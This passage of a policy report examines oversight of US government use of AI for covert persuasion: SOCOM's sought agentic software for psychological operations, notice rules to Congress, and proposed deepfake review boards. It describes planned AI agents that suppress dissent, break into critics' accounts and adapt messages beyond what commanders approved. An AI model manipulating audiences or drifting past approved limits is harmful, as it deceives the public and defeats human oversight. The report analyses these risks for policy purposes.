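# Oversight of Government Use of AI for Persuasion and Influence

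## Government persuasion, automated content and the bodies that oversee them

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does. Democratic governments run such operations abroad through their armed forces, intelligence services and diplomats, and they also run campaigns aimed at their own citizens, for instance on vaccination or army recruitment. The message may be true or false, and the government may acknowledge or hide its role. Oversight means having some power to authorise, inspect or stop an operation, and several bodies usually share that power unevenly. Governments are now acquiring AI systems that write, target and adapt messages, so overseers may soon face more messages than anyone can read.

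### The Special Operations Command document

The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* described in August 2025 a document listing technology that US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which is responsible for the country's special operations forces, wanted to buy. SOCOM wanted "agentic" AI, software that pursues a goal through many steps with little human instruction, for its military information support operations (MISO). MISO is the US military's name for psychological operations aimed at foreign audiences, though the older name, "psychological operations", has returned to official use. The software would scrape online discussion, analyse it and answer posts in line with the operation's objectives. It would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material that friendly posts could cite. If a person or group tried to discredit the messages, the software should be able to enter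 their "profiles, networks, and systems" and use what it found to write messages aimed specifically at them. Planners would test campaigns on simulated individuals and groups, and on "comprehensive models of entire societies".

SOCOM's spokesman, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that the Defense Department's Responsible AI framework requires human oversight and decision-making for all such tools. He added that the command's online MISO work complies with US law and does not target the American public. (Whether messages released abroad stay abroad is another matter, which Senate investigators in the 1970s called fallout.)

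SOCOM wanted the software because online discussion moves too fast for service members to keep up, which is in tension with the promise of human oversight. Lessard did not specify whether a person would approve the aim of a campaign, its themes or every post. Approving every post would be hard while answering large numbers of strangers in real time. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus*, an essay in favour of American use of such agents, describes a process in which people first validate the sources, and agents then scrape, sort and analyse the material and can also write the content. An official could truthfully apply the term "human oversight" to even less involvement, such as that in a University of Southern California simulation reported by The Washington Times (2026). A person set the goal and assembled the team of agents, which then wrote their own posts, learned what gained traction and copied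 one another's successes without further guidance.

The document is a procurement wish list of equipment that SOCOM hoped to buy within five to seven years, so none of this shows that the system exists. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* reported that same summer that the command had added agentic AI to its broad agency announcement, a notice inviting research proposals. The Intercept's document may well belong to that announcement, but neither outlet connected the two, and the passage that DefenseScoop quoted concerned unmanned vehicles.

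The later public record is suggestive at most. In December 2025 SOCOM invited companies to demonstrate agentic AI for special operations in general at a Florida air base the following April, according to CDO Magazine's *SOCOM Invites Third Parties to Showcase Agentic AI Capabilities* (2025). That April, Anderson and Bradley, the civilian and military heads of special operations, told a Senate committee in their *Statement for the Record* (2026) that their forces use information operations to counter coercion and "expose malign influence". They also asked for steady funding for AI research, but did not link it to information operations. A programme manager quoted in Defense One's *Smaller, easier, smarter* (2026) said that units already use generative AI "heavily", and gave resource allocation and force deployment as the examples. DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*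 (2026) describes an October contract for joint military campaigning, a term too broad to show whether the contract covers influence work.

Two other items come closer. Soldier Systems' *The Invisible Front* (2026) reported in May that Army psychological operations soldiers had tested Ghost Machine, a rugged portable AI system, at a training centre in Louisiana. MilitarySpot described the system as a way to create and send out messages on the spot. In June, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (2026) identified La Tilde, a site in Spanish and English that mixes personal finance guides with praise for American military efforts and relies heavily on AI. An unnamed defence official attributed the site to SOCOM's southern branch, according to a summary by PureSource News, while US Southern Command denied funding or operating it. There is therefore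 decent evidence that AI already makes some of the content. Public evidence shows only that SOCOM has asked for a fully automated content operation, in which software also chooses the targets and replies to them with little human work on each message.

### Hidden is not the same as false

Persuasion is attributed when the audience knows that the government is the source, and hidden when it does not. Practitioners have long used a finer scale with three colours. In white propaganda, the true source is open. In grey propaganda, the source is vague or unstated. Black propaganda is falsely attributed to somebody else, often the enemy.

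American military work provides examples of white, grey and black propaganda. Around 2008, SOCOM launched a set of foreign-language news sites, including Al-Shorfa, which were white because they openly acknowledged their US military sponsorship. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026), an analysis by a Georgetown University researcher who has tracked the sites for years, recounts their history. Al-Fassel, an Arabic-language site that appeared in 2023, is grey. Its About page describes it as "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government" but doesn't mention the military, and DiResta notes that its social media profiles carried no disclosure at all. An Army instructor described a black propaganda technique to a reporter in Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones to train* (2024). A soldier could clone an enemy commander's voice, from as little as thirty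 seconds of audio on good hardware, and use it to convince the enemy that the commander had been captured.

The colours classify a message by its source, whether or not it is true. DiResta studied Entorno Diario, a now defunct site for Latin America from the same network as Al-Fassel, and recovered 553 of its pages. About 70 percent of the articles mentioned China or Chinese entities, and none appeared to show Chinese involvement in the region favourably. Yet DiResta checked 42 articles that the site had promoted on X, with two language models as assistants, and found only one major factual error, a confusion between a Colombian gang and a Mexican one. The slant came from which facts the site chose and how it combined them. One article linked two true facts, the murder of a woman in Bogotá and a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, on the grounds that the ambulance had to go further.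 The sample is modest, but it shows that a government can hide its role while saying mostly accurate things.

Officials can also lie openly, as when they make a false statement from a podium. Some operations both conceal their source and spread falsehoods, as the Pentagon's secret campaign against a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines did. Oversight bodies need different remedies for concealment and falsehood. A label showing who paid for a post doesn't correct a false claim in it, and a fact-checker may find every sentence accurate but not learn who wrote it.

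In traditional usage, a clandestine operation is one whose existence is secret, such as a hidden reconnaissance mission, while a covert operation may be visible but conceals its sponsor. Hidden persuasion is therefore almost always covert, since people have to see a message to be persuaded by it. US law nevertheless classifies unacknowledged military influence operations as "clandestine" and keeps them outside the rules for covert action. Much of the argument over who must approve these operations depends on that choice of word.

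### Who can look, and when

The bodies that might check an influence operation differ most in their timing.

| Overseer | When it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive approval (a president, minister, commander or review board) | Before, and again if the operation needs renewal | Refuse, delay or narrow the operation |
| Legislative committee | Before or after the start, depending on the notification rule; yearly through the budget | Question officials, hold hearings, withhold money; it seldom has a veto over a single operation |
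| Auditor | Mostly after, sometimes while a programme runs | Examine spending and management, and recommend changes |
| Inspector general | During or after | Demand records and interview staff inside the department; recommend but not command |
| Court | Usually after, once somebody with standing sues; earlier only if the law requires a judge's permission or a judge grants an injunction | Rule an operation unlawful and order it to stop |
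| Independent body | Before, during or after, as its founding law provides | Read secret records and report on them |
| Press and outside researchers | Almost always after the messages are public | Expose the operation, with no right to see records and no power to halt it |

Overseers can have formal power but little practical effect. Congress controls funding, and in 2014 it nominally defunded SOCOM's news sites, but DiResta recounts that they seem simply to have reappeared under new names, with less prominent acknowledgements of who paid for them. Auditors and inspectors general have legal access, but often to matters only loosely related to the messages. *Special Operations Forces* (2026), a report by GAO, whose auditors work for Congress, called for better monitoring of what SOCOM buys. The Defense Department's inspector general has also examined psychological operations and found, as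 Task & Purpose reported, that the Army had too few soldiers for the job, which does little to help an overseer judge whether the messages are deceptive.

The most visible correction of recent years began outside government. In August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and the analysis firm Graphika published a study, co-written by DiResta, of well over a hundred Pentagon-linked accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. Many used fake personas. A month later the Washington Post reported that senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl had ordered a review of such activity. The aftermath was mixed. DiResta found a newer network that appears to reach people through paid advertising, without fake personas. But The Intercept (2026) found from archived pages that the surviving older sites had stopped naming US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, as their sponsor and had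 switched to the generic line about the US government budget.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight, and their terms became standard among scholars of the subject. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's conduct through documents, hearings and site visits, hoping to catch violations and deter others. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups monitor the agency and complain when it wrongs them, and they step in only after a complaint. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress's apparent neglect of oversight was mostly a sensible preference for fire alarms. They reasoned that patrols use up time on conduct that no voter minds, whereas with fire alarms, complainants find the problems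 and legislators get the credit for fixing them.

The argument depends on somebody being able to raise the alarm. That person must notice the operation, know whom to blame, and be able to reach an official who cares. Hidden persuasion abroad makes each of these harder, and its audience cannot vote in the country responsible.

DiResta's data show the problem unusually directly. The network's main accounts on X collected more than 67 million views, apparently mostly through paid promotion. Some readers were suspicious. On Entorno Diario's posts, 24 users requested about 31 fact-checks from Grok, the platform's AI assistant, and one reader asked who was paying to advertise a post. But suspicion tended to fall on the wrong party. One user repeatedly asked Grok whether Al-Fassel was "Zionist", and a reader-written note on an Entorno Diario post blamed bot farms run by government supporters. Across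 the whole network, DiResta found one user who correctly identified US government funding, and Grok never did in the replies DiResta reviewed. People who reply publicly are a small, self-selected group, so this does not measure how many readers guessed right in private. Still, a complaint against Israel or a local government does not reach a committee in Washington.

That leaves detection to people with forensic skills and some luck. DiResta connected the sites through shared web-tracking code and Google's public archive of advertisements, which showed that a long-standing Pentagon contractor had paid to promote them. X keeps no comparable archive, so paid promotion there had to be inferred from view counts. Automation could remove more of these traces. Older bot networks were detectable by their repetition, but the agents in the California simulation wrote every post afresh.

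### Four views

If complaints will be rare, someone has to decide how much to check in advance and who should do the checking. One view is that officials within the operating department should approve hidden operations quickly and notify legislators, because influence work loses its value when it is late. Small Wars Journal's *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (2026) opens with an operator waiting for permission to publish entirely true material. A second view is that a board from several departments should weigh each deceptive use before it goes ahead. The strictest view is that democratic governments should persuade only under their own name. A fourth is that some secret programmes are tolerable if an inspector outside the agency has a legal right to see the records and report on them.

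The disagreement is partly about whether a democracy may ever morally conceal that it is the source of a message, and whether the answer depends on the audience. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that he would not be so concerned if foreign soldiers were misled about the time of a raid. Few people would say the same of patients deciding on a vaccine. Much of the rest is practical, such as how much delay harms an operation, and whether a committee controls anything if officials must inform it but do not need its consent. When software writes the messages, another question is whether a reviewer can judge the operation from the plan and a sample of its output, or whether the conduct that matters happens in the replies nobody read.

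## The case for fast approval inside government with notice to legislators

Armies have long tried to influence enemies and nearby civilians without the head of government approving every leaflet. Supporters of fast internal approval argue from this practice. They think it odd that a commander who may order an air strike under standing rules should have to wait a week to rebut a false rumour. The commander knows the audience, answers to superiors for mistakes and can act while the rumour is still spreading. Legislators notified afterwards still control the operation's budget and can question whoever approved it, so they can restrain a programme without delaying any one message.

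US law already gives the military something close to fast internal approval with notice to legislators. Congress exempted military influence work from stricter rules written mainly with the CIA in mind, and then added separate duties to inform legislators.

### The presidential finding

The covert action statute (50 U.S.C. 3093) covers activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the US government intends its role to stay hidden. Secret propaganda fits that description. Before an agency can begin, the president must issue a written finding that the action is necessary to support an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide first, but staff must record the decision at the time and turn that record into a written finding within 48 hours.

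A finding names every agency that will take a significant part and states whether outsiders will too. It cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a US statute and, except in emergencies, it cannot approve something that has already happened. Congress wrote that last rule in 1991, some years after President Reagan signed a finding in which he tried to approve the CIA's earlier help with an arms shipment to Iran.

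The president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why. The president must report significant changes to an operation in the same way.

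Advance notice gives a committee member who thinks a plan is reckless time to tell the president so before anyone carries it out, although the committees never vote on the operation.

### How military influence left that system

The statute exempts several kinds of activity from these rules, including "traditional military activities", which it does not define. The legislators who negotiated the 1991 text said they meant operations under a military commander that were connected to hostilities, where the hostilities were under way or their planning had been approved. Leaflets urging soldiers to surrender before an invasion would qualify, but an anonymous website that tries to turn the citizens of a peaceful country against Chinese loans is much harder to fit under the exemption.

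Section 1631 of the defence act for 2020, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, removed the doubt. Congress affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct clandestine operations in the information environment to defend the United States, its allies and its "interests", including influence work in places where nobody is fighting. It also declared that any such clandestine operation "shall be considered a traditional military activity" for the purposes of the covert action statute.

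To qualify, an operation needs authorisation from the president or the defence secretary, and the government must intend that the operation will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. It must also have a military purpose, from a broad list that includes carrying out an approved military plan, defending against "malicious influence activities", and supporting military operations short of hostilities through means that include "influence". The section does not specify how detailed the authorisation must be, so a secretary might approve one operation or a whole class of them.

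Chesney (2019), a University of Texas law professor, examined the provision in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA* shortly before it became law. He concluded that Congress was referring to military covert action and had deliberately kept the covert action rules from applying. Without the new section, lawyers would have argued at length over whether influence work unconnected to any expected fighting could count as traditional military activity. Chesney did not object to the military having this role. Congress had done the same for military cyber operations a year earlier, and he thought that system had worked rather well.

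If the CIA runs an anonymous website, the president signs a finding, and the intelligence committees normally hear about it before the first article appears. If a military command runs the same site for the same readers under the defense secretary's authority, it now needs no finding, and other committees hear about it later.

Chesney thought it would be "awfully risky" to leave the covert action system without replacing it. Section 1631 replaced it with quarterly briefings to the congressional defence committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers). Officials must describe each command's significant operations from the previous quarter, the legal authorities and limits that applied, and any work with other agencies. Chesney approved of the rule that every clandestine operation counts as significant, which prevents officials from leaving one out by calling it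 minor.

He objected that the cyber rules required notice of sensitive operations within 48 hours but the new section had no equivalent, which he called "probably a mistake". The briefing schedule supports his objection. A campaign that began on 1 January would be covered in a briefing held between April and the end of June, so the committees could wait almost six months to hear of it.

### Notice within 48 hours

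Congress answered the criticism in December 2022 with a new section of the U.S. Code, 10 U.S.C. 398. The defence secretary must now notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of the execution of any new MISO plan that the commander of a combatant command has approved. (Combatant commands are the headquarters that run US military operations in a region or, like SOCOM, in a speciality.) The same deadline applies to any change in the scope of an existing plan. Each notice of a plan must contain:

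- a description of the MISO programme that the plan supports
- the plan's objectives
- the intended audience
- the tactics, techniques and procedures
- the personnel who carry out or support the operation
- the expected cost in the current and following fiscal years
- the expected duration and desired outcome
- anything else the secretary considers appropriate

The secretary must also send the committees a report within 90 days of the end of each fiscal year on every MISO plan conducted that year, including each plan's objectives, audience, means of distribution and cost. A separate subsection bars spending on clandestine operations designed to influence Americans.

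The 2022 law goes further than Chesney had asked because it covers every new MISO plan, including those that openly acknowledge their sponsor, and not only the sensitive ones. But it is also narrower, because it requires notice to the committees of each new plan and not of each operation or message under it. The committees still rely on the quarterly briefing to learn about clandestine information work that isn't MISO, such as some kinds of military deception.

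The list does not mention automation. An official could describe it under tactics and techniques, and a conscientious one probably would. But a notice that mentioned "engagement with online audiences through social media" might satisfy the wording whether forty soldiers typed the replies or one soldier supervised software that wrote them all. The item on personnel could mislead, since a small staff would suggest a small operation. The law also leaves "change in scope" undefined, so a command that handed its writing to an AI system but kept the same objectives and audience could argue that the scope had not changed.

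| | Covert action | Clandestine military influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The president, in a written finding | The president or defence secretary authorises the operation; a combatant commander approves the MISO plan |
| Which committees hear | Intelligence committees of both chambers, or eight senior members in extraordinary cases | Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers |
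| When | Normally before the action starts | Within 48 hours after a new plan starts or its scope changes, then in quarterly briefings and an annual report |
| What they can do | Object before the start, question officials, restrict money, change the law | Question officials, restrict money, change the law, usually once messages are already out |

Neither route gives legislators a veto. On paper, the military route produces more frequent reports, and the committees that receive them also write the defence budget, which makes it easier for them to cut off a programme. But they lose the chance to discuss the programme before it starts, and stopping a website's funding in its second month can't withdraw what people have already read.

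### Parameters instead of permission

Colonel John Wilcox, an Army civil affairs officer, set out the practitioners' case in Small Wars Journal in April 2026. In his opening scenario, a deepfake of an allied commander committing a war crime has reached three million views while an operator's truthful exposé has waited more than 72 hours for a legal review designed for air strikes. Instead of requiring permission for every action, Wilcox wants senior officials to set limits in advance and let practitioners act freely within them, on the understanding that doing nothing is usually riskier than doing something imperfect. He also argues that much of the present delay is not legally required, and that staff officers add steps because an old doctrinal pamphlet mentions them.

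The scenario is imaginary, and Wilcox gives no figures for how long real approvals take. It is also a favourable case, since few people object to publishing true material promptly. Still, the operator in the scenario is waiting for the department's own lawyers, not for Congress, and a notice that arrives two days after a plan starts could not hold it up. The demand for speed is therefore an argument against reviewing each message inside the department, and perhaps against a board of several departments, but it gives no reason to tell legislators less.

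The argument also rests on scale. Wilcox writes that an adversary can use generative AI to put out thousands of versions of a message for pennies, while American officials spend weeks debating a single rebuttal. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, similarly told The Intercept that China and Russia already run influence campaigns with AI at scale, and that countering them probably requires AI responses at scale. If that is right, there would be too many messages to approve individually, however quickly lawyers worked. Wilcox and Marcellino describe the threat, but whether large volumes of replies counter it is an empirical question that their descriptions do not settle.

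Erol Yayboke's essay for CSIS accepts the need for AI agents but sets conditions on their use. Yayboke argues that the United States should use them abroad and never on its own population. It need not "play fair" against foreign targets, but it should reduce the risk to civilians, and no AI-assisted content should encourage or excuse harm to them. People should have "multiple points of control" over the process. Yayboke has a commercial interest in the field he recommends expanding, because he is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, which uses AI to analyse online opinion, a position the essay discloses.

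Yayboke's control points would add places where work can queue, which is what Wilcox complains about. The two positions are compatible only if the control points come early or rarely. People could approve the sources, audience and limits before launch, then step in when the software meets a case outside those limits. Yayboke does not specify whether a person should also release each message, and that choice determines whether the system could respond as fast as both men want.

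Representative Joe Wilson proposed a study of a version of Wilcox's idea in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO EN BLOC 1*, a package of amendments to the 2027 defence bill. According to the amendment's findings, a Pentagon directive creates a bottleneck by concentrating authority over information operations in the combatant commanders, four-star officers with many other duties. In other kinds of warfare, colonels and officers below them routinely approve tactical actions. The defence secretary would report on whether colonels or Navy captains could approve tactical information operations, and on alternatives such as more staff or advance authority for "preapproved categories" of activity. Wilson's text is more cautious than Wilcox's article, acknowledging that influence work carries unusual foreign policy, legal and escalation risks, which may justify keeping considerable oversight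 at senior level.

As Congress wrote the notice rule, delegating approval would reduce the notice that is supposed to justify faster approval. The 48-hour duty is triggered by a new plan "approved by the commander of a combatant command". If a colonel approved a self-contained plan, a literal reading would require no notice of it. If the colonel approved operations under an existing plan, the committees would hear only about a change in scope. Wilson's study would examine how combatant commanders and the secretary could keep track of what colonels approve, but its list of questions does not mention keeping Congress informed. Congress could fix the rule simply by applying the duty to any new MISO plan, regardless of who signs it.

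Wilcox's proposal for manpower also weakens the case. He argues that the force should build up a network of helpers that includes "privateers", meaning contractors and influencers who work outside military channels, and "pirates", local networks that do unpleasant work uniformed forces cannot. Internal approval is appealing largely because of the chain of command, in which a colonel can lose a career for exceeding the parameters. An influencer paid through a contractor is outside that chain and may never have seen the parameters.

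Even when approval is internal, people other than the operators can judge their work. The 2020 act created a Senate-confirmed adviser who oversees information operations across the department and sets standards for when the department should acknowledge them. It also required the secretary to choose an office to measure the effects of these operations, organisationally independent of the units that run them. These checks are sensible for a system built on delegation, but they remain inside the department, and the adviser reports to the same secretary who authorises the operations.

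### Approving a plan when software writes the messages

Commanders did not read every leaflet in earlier wars either. Staff and contractors wrote the text, and the commander approved the audience, the themes and perhaps a few samples. Defenders of plan-level approval can fairly reply that AI changes who writes the text but not who is responsible for it. Software might even follow written limits more consistently than a dozen contractors would.

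How much the commander's approval means then depends on the kind of limit. Limits on country, language, spending and end date are easy to enforce, because ordinary code can block most posts that break them. Other limits require judgement about each message, such as whether it is true, whether it encourages harm to civilians, and whether it contradicts American diplomacy that week. A commander who sets these limits is relying on a forecast of how the system will apply them. If the forecast is wrong, the system may repeat the same mistake in thousands of conversations at once, whereas a dozen human writers would at least make different mistakes.

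Wilcox's exposé was a finished document that a lawyer could read in an afternoon, and a commander could predict its contents fairly well from a category such as "true, sourced reports of foreign corruption." The software SOCOM wants would write its replies to strangers and critics during the operation, so the commander would sign the plan before any of those replies existed. The commander could still know the purpose, audience and methods. But much of what could make the operation wrong or embarrassing is in what the system writes to a particular person, which the plan can describe only in general terms.

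The notice rule has the same problem, because it works only when somebody decides to change the plan. A system that adapted to its audience unprompted, like the agents in the University of Southern California simulation, might drift towards a new theme or a different group of readers who responded well. No commander would have approved the shift, and staff might not have noticed it, so nobody would think to notify Congress. The system could also write a great deal in the 48 hours before a notice was due. Even at one reply a minute, it would write 2,880 replies.

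Testing could narrow the gap. Yayboke suggests that AI could simulate thousands of possible outcomes before an operation starts. A commander who had read a few hundred trial conversations would know more about the coming campaign than most predecessors knew about theirs. Yayboke offers no evidence that simulated audiences predict real ones, so the trials would be a better guide to what the system tends to write than to how people will react, but what the system writes matters more for approval.

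Approving a plan can therefore still be informed approval, but only if the plan covers the system as well as the campaign. The commander would need to approve a particular version of the software, with test results, a statement of what it may change on its own, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask a person. A new model, or permission to hold conversations where the old system only drafted posts, would count as a change in scope. Approval would be slower at the start than Wilcox would like, but quick afterwards. This approach suits short, factual replies on a settled theme far better than open-ended conversation with individuals. The secretary could include all of this in the notices now, without a new law, under the item for anything else appropriate. Checking that the system behaved as approved would still require samples and logs of its messages.

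### The defence acts for 2026 and 2027

Congress has recently shown more interest in defining this kind of work than in changing who is told about it. In its report on the 2026 bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that the Pentagon lacked "strategic clarity" on cognitive warfare, a loose term for efforts to shape how an opponent or a population thinks. The committee wanted a report on the subject, according to HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare*. Wilcox writes that the final act requires a definition of the term and an assessment of "narrative intelligence", roughly the study of how stories take hold in a population before they feed a mass movement. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes another provision, which requires the Pentagon and the Office of the Director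 of National Intelligence to study Russian and Chinese influence operations. None of these three measures creates a new approval step or a new duty to report American operations.

The 2027 bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House committee approved its version on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). On 23 July, Senate leaders withdrew a motion to take up the Senate version (BillTrack50, 2026). The House bill may well include Wilson's study, though the evidence is indirect. The version that the committee sent to the House includes a measure on underground operations from the same package of amendments (Bill Sponsor, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), and committees usually vote on such packages as a whole.

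The basic duties seem likely to remain in law. None of the special operations subcommittee's proposals in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would amend section 1631 or the 48-hour rule. The subcommittee would repeal one related requirement that it calls outdated, a briefing on the Pentagon's plan to counter adversaries in the information environment.

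Another of the subcommittee's proposals would withhold a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until the secretary certifies that the department has given Congress the execute orders it owes. These orders set military operations in motion, and the defence act for fiscal year 2025 already requires the department to hand over copies. The subcommittee also complained that the department had not supplied information it had requested about a review of foreign assistance. Neither dispute is specifically about influence operations, but both bear on notice as a method of control. The case for fast approval assumes that the department will tell legislators what the law requires, and the subcommittee proposed withholding the travel money because it doubts this. Still, the episode partly supports the scheme, since control of the budget gives a committee some way to respond.

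Renaming military information support operations could cast doubt on whether they still require notice. Representative Trent Kelly's amendment, in the same package as Wilson's, would replace that term with "psychological and cognitive warfare" in the statute that lists special operations activities, but the notice rule would keep the old term. The argument that renamed operations no longer need notice would be weak, but the word "clandestine" has already moved a whole class of operations from one set of rules to another, so Congress would be wise to change both statutes together.

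The bills mostly encourage faster adoption of automation. Another amendment would direct SOCOM to brief the House committee by January 2027 on AI tools that map local opinion and "influence networks" and forecast how populations will behave. The briefing would cover whether civil affairs brigades, regional special operations commands and combatant command planners could have these tools sooner. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the Senate bill lists a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed". The Senate text, as shown on Bill Sponsor, also has a section calling for a report on emerging technology and cognitive warfare.

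Two proposals could still supply some of what the MISO notices lack. The Senate bill would write into law the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, with standards for human judgement, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL* proposes a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents across the department. Either could apply to persuasion software if officials classed it as a covered AI capability and treated a false or misdirected message as an incident. The Senate summary does not mention influence operations or MISO in describing the review, so the department itself would probably decide how to class the software.

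## The case for a review board before each deceptive use

When a department approves its own deception, the officials who want the operation also judge its harms, many of which fall on other people. A fake video that helps a commander for two days may make people distrust the country's diplomats for years. Supporters of a review board want officials from several departments to weigh such harms before anyone releases a fake, and to refuse by default.

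Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) proposed such a board in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a Brookings Institution paper. They argued that democracies should be reluctant to use deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, because democratic politics depends on an informed public. They also thought democracies should not answer an enemy's fake propaganda with their own. But they expected military and intelligence officials to want deepfakes anyway. The hardware might cost no more than $10,000, and a fake of a Russian general ordering a withdrawal could let relief supplies into a besieged Ukrainian city. They also noted that the United States reportedly used a vaccination programme in Pakistan to check whether Osama bin Laden lived at a compound there, despite the risk to trust in later health campaigns. A government that accepted that risk might also accept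 the risks of a deepfake.

They therefore recommended a "Deepfakes Equities Process" for fakes aimed at high-profile targets. "Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests different departments have in a decision.

### How officials handle software flaws

The name and method come from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which US officials use when an agency discovers a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The government can tell the maker, which makes the product's users safer once a fix is out, or keep the flaw secret so that American spies and soldiers can use it to break into foreign systems. If the flaw stays secret, any criminal or foreign agency that finds it can use it too.

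Zero Day, a cybersecurity newsletter, describes how the government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The agency that found the flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to alert the other member agencies. They then have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. The members include the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Energy and State. They weigh the flaw's value for spying, policing or war against the danger to the public and to critical infrastructure, and vote if they cannot agree. Under a 2017 charter, they must favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. Each year they reconsider any flaw they have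 kept secret.

The government wrote the first charter for this procedure in 2010, but agencies did not follow it for the next three years. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, said that only the NSA was reviewing flaws then, under its own internal version of the policy. Agencies still do not have to review flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement.

The intelligence committees receive a classified report each year. The public part for 2023, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, fills less than a page. Officials disclosed 39 flaws that year, ten of which they had considered in earlier years. They could not say how many the makers had since fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not track this. The appendix does not give the number of flaws they kept secret, so outsiders cannot check whether officials favour disclosure. The law requires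 only the reporting, and a president can rewrite the rest of the process.

### Seven questions and a planned genocide

In *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a report for CSIS, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024) worked out what a deepfake board would ask. They presented five hypothetical cases to six people, including two retired generals, a former head of a US intelligence agency and a former White House lawyer. The cases concerned a disputed foreign election, a planned genocide, an imminent invasion, a stock market crash caused by a criminal's deepfake, and a drug company that plants flawed designs on its own network to mislead thieves.

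All six thought governments should not aim deepfakes at their own citizens. They also agreed that a government should not spread lies to help a private company, which ruled out the stock market fake. All but one liked the decoy designs, which only someone who stole them would see. Six people, mostly from national security, can't represent experts in general, but their reasons helped shape the report's seven factors.

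In the genocide case, the leader of an imaginary country plans to kill a minority that makes up about 15 percent of the population. His intelligence chief wants to overthrow him with Western help. A Western intelligence agency has made videos in which the leader boasts of robbing the treasury, calls most of the majority group stupid and admits that the minority poses no threat. The agency hopes the videos will turn the public against him.

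| Factor | What officials should ask | The genocide videos |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Will it work, and would an honest method work better? | Doubtful. The leader can denounce the videos as a foreign plot, and real evidence might persuade more people |
| Audience | Who will see it, and could it reach people at home? | A whole country, and probably the rest of the world |
| Harms | Could innocent people get hurt? | Troops may kill protesters, and the next leader may be no better, but inaction may mean mass murder |
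| Law | Does it comply with international law? | The planned atrocity may justify it |
| Target | Whom does it depict? | A national leader, so the bar for approval is at its highest |
| Goal | Does it prevent immediate harm, or serve some lesser aim? | It is meant to prevent a genocide |
| Traceability | Could anyone trace it to the government, and what would follow? | The intelligence chief could reveal it, and better detection software may expose it later |

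The goal and the law both support using the videos. The target and the risk of exposure are serious objections, but a president might well accept both to prevent a genocide. The harms are hard to compare when nobody knows what the leader will do next. The decision therefore depends on how well the videos would work and who would see them.

If the agency has real evidence of the leader's plans, it could send that evidence to people through the country's mobile phone network. He would find it harder to refute than the fakes, which would then add little. If someone exposed the fakes, he could also dismiss genuine evidence of the killings as another forgery, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". One retired general would accept a fake that recreated real events nobody had been able to film, but the agency has invented these boasts. Lawfare's *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*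 describes a gentler version, fake videos of chauvinistic leaders telling their followers not to use violence. That would lower the risk of unrest, though the leaders could still deny the videos within hours.

A fake is much easier to justify if only a handful of people see it. Byman and colleagues suggest circulating one among the country's leaders to trick them into leaving an area exposed while the minority escapes. It would have to convince only a few people briefly, and the public would see it only if somebody leaked it. The report does not say how much each factor should count, so two conscientious boards could still disagree. The questions are useful mainly because they force the proposing agency to explain why the truth would not work.

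Legal review would probably stop few proposals. In war, international law forbids perfidy, such as luring enemy soldiers into an ambush with a fake Red Cross message, but it permits ruses such as bogus enemy orders. In peacetime, a state breaks the rule against intervention only if it coerces another state, and propaganda about a foreign election usually isn't coercive. A fake could therefore pass a legal review inside the Pentagon, like the one that delayed the operator in Wilcox's scenario, even if diplomats would consider it a disaster.

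Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian conclude that democratic governments should generally not use deepfakes, because exposure would damage their credibility, but that rare cases deserve serious consideration. Their interviewees largely accepted three exceptions: an immediate threat, retaliation for another government's deepfakes, and public education. Two months later, their *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (2024) described retaliation only with clearly labelled fakes. Labelled fakes don't deceive anyone, so the main remaining case for deception is a grave and imminent danger in which very few people would see the fake.

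### Who would sit on the board, and who would decide

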